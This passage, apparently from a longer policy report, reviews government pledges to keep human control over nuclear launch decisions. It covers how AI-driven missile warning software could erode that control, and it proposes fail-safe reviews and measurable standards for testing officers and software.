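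### What governments have promised

The United States made its promise in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. Britain had made one in June 2022 in its defence policy on AI. The United States, Britain and France also submitted a joint paper to the August 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a narrower statement when they met in Peru in November 2024.

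| Commitment | Key wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2022 | A person stays "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | National policy |
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint political statement |
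| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by two leaders |

None of these pledges is a treaty. A new government can change national policy, and a summit statement has no inspections, definitions or penalties. The statement with Xi still mattered politically because it was the first time the leaders of the United States and China had said this together.

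In 2023 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill to ban the use of federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass. The defence authorisation act of December 2024 contains a weaker provision, which declares as national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the forces carry out a president's decision. The provision creates no offence, and it concerns carrying out the decision more than the warning that leads to it.

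United Nations General Assembly resolutions on this subject are recommendations. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI, which only Russia and North Korea opposed. A year later it adopted one specifically on the risks of AI in nuclear command, by more than 110 votes to fewer than ten, with over 40 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes show that they were unwilling to endorse the principle of human control in that form, but not that they want automated launch, since nuclear powers often oppose resolutions that other states draft about their weapons.

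The NPT doesn't deal with how a state decides to launch. Its 2022 review conference ended without an agreed document because Russia objected, so the three Western governments' promise remained their own. The 2026 review gave governments another chance to take up the subject. Even a unanimous final document would have been only a political commitment, because changing the treaty requires a separate amendment. In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements to turn human control from "a broad political principle" into "operational safeguards", which suggests that the conference hadn't produced them.

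Russia's position is the least clear of the major powers'. Jensen and colleagues list it among seven nuclear-armed states that have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control. The others are the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; Israel and North Korea are not on the list. But in May 2024 an American official was still publicly urging Russia and China to match the Western promise. Xi Jinping did so in part that November, but Vladimir Putin has made no well-known equivalent pledge.

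Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This seems to conflict with Yarynich's account of Perimeter, in which the bunker crew makes the final decision, unless activating the system counts as the president's decision. Moscow has never publicly explained how the doctrine applies to Perimeter.

### The warning behind the decision

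Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who personally orders a launch keeps the promise, even if software has produced a false warning of incoming missiles.

The 2022 American wording goes further because it includes actions "critical to informing" the president, so the criticism that the pledges ignore warning altogether is too harsh in its case. But the text doesn't define which actions are critical or what a person in the loop must be able to do. The term covers both an officer who reads a confidence score from a screen and passes it on, and one who examines the radar track himself, asks a colleague and rejects the score.

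The Pentagon's planned threat engine could test that wording. The United States would arguably be breaking its own policy if an alert went through an "automated workflow" into nuclear warning without anyone reviewing it, but it could claim to be complying even if an analyst had only two seconds to approve each alert.

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that human control is important but not sufficient. AI can influence how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an enemy's intentions. It can also shorten the time for a decision so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up. She thinks it is unclear what meaningful human control would consist of in that situation.

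Automation bias can make this worse even when there is plenty of time. But software can also support human control. A program that identified a false track in one minute instead of five would give a president four more minutes to think, as long as nobody shortened the deadline in response.

### Fail-safe reviews and testable standards

Williams recommends fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of a country's nuclear systems meant to guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct such reviews with AI specifically in mind.

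Williams says AI may undermine assumptions that earlier reviewers could make, such as that systems behave largely as designed and can be adequately tested before anyone depends on them. There is also a shortage of people able to review these systems, because those who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

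A review by inspectors with access to the warning system could settle some questions about false signals that outsiders can't. The inspectors could replay recorded fireballs through the actual sensors and software, disconnect a communication line at the same moment, and see what the officer's display showed. They could also check whether a filter hides the tracks it rejects. A country could do this alone, without revealing anything to an enemy, so it is much easier than a treaty.

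A review examines the system as it is on one day, but developers keep changing machine-learning software. SciTec advertises that it can continuously improve the American warning system, and the false-track software needs new training data whenever a new weapon appears. A change that improves the detection of hypersonic missiles might make the software worse at recognising fireballs. Reviewers would therefore need a fixed set of tests for every update, as well as a large inspection every few years.

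Measurable standards would make the promises easier to check by showing whether the person in the loop can do anything useful. A government could require, for example, that officers reject at least 95 per cent of realistic false alarms in surprise drills. By the 3 ÷ n rule, they would have to reject 60 in a row to demonstrate this with reasonable confidence. It could also require that officers always see the original sensor data beside the software's output, and that an alert never moves to the next level without a recorded human judgement.

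Jensen and colleagues recommend testing language models by asking each question repeatedly, shuffling the options, changing the country being advised, and checking whether the list of options leaves out answers the model would otherwise give. A model that changes its recommendation when the options are reordered would fail, and no one would need to judge whether its advice was good.

Other countries would still have trouble verifying any of this. Warning software is secret, and an enemy who could inspect it might learn how to fool it. Governments could publish their standards but keep the test results secret, which would let outsiders judge the rules but not whether anyone followed them. Russia and the United States could also exchange general descriptions of what their officers must check before they report an attack. The descriptions would fall well short of proof, but each country would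 learn more from them than from a one-sentence pledge of human control.

### Whether governments would delegate a launch anyway

Some people in the field think automated launch is unlikely because no government would want it. A leader who lets software start a nuclear war gives up his greatest power and may die because of a programming error. Stengel told C4ISRNET that he had "never heard of replacing the human" in missile warning. Past decisions fit this view, since Washington cut back predelegation and Moscow apparently rejected a fully automatic trigger for Perimeter.

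But both governments had first moved far towards automatic retaliation because they feared losing the ability to strike back, and new weapons could revive that fear. The record suggests that leaders dislike delegating a launch in calm times, but it is weaker evidence of how a leader would act when expecting an attack within days.

Even if no government ever automates the launch, leaders will increasingly depend on software to assess what is happening. Militaries want this software because they have more satellites, more tracks to follow and too few analysts. They can adopt it one update at a time, without anyone having to decide to let a machine start a war.
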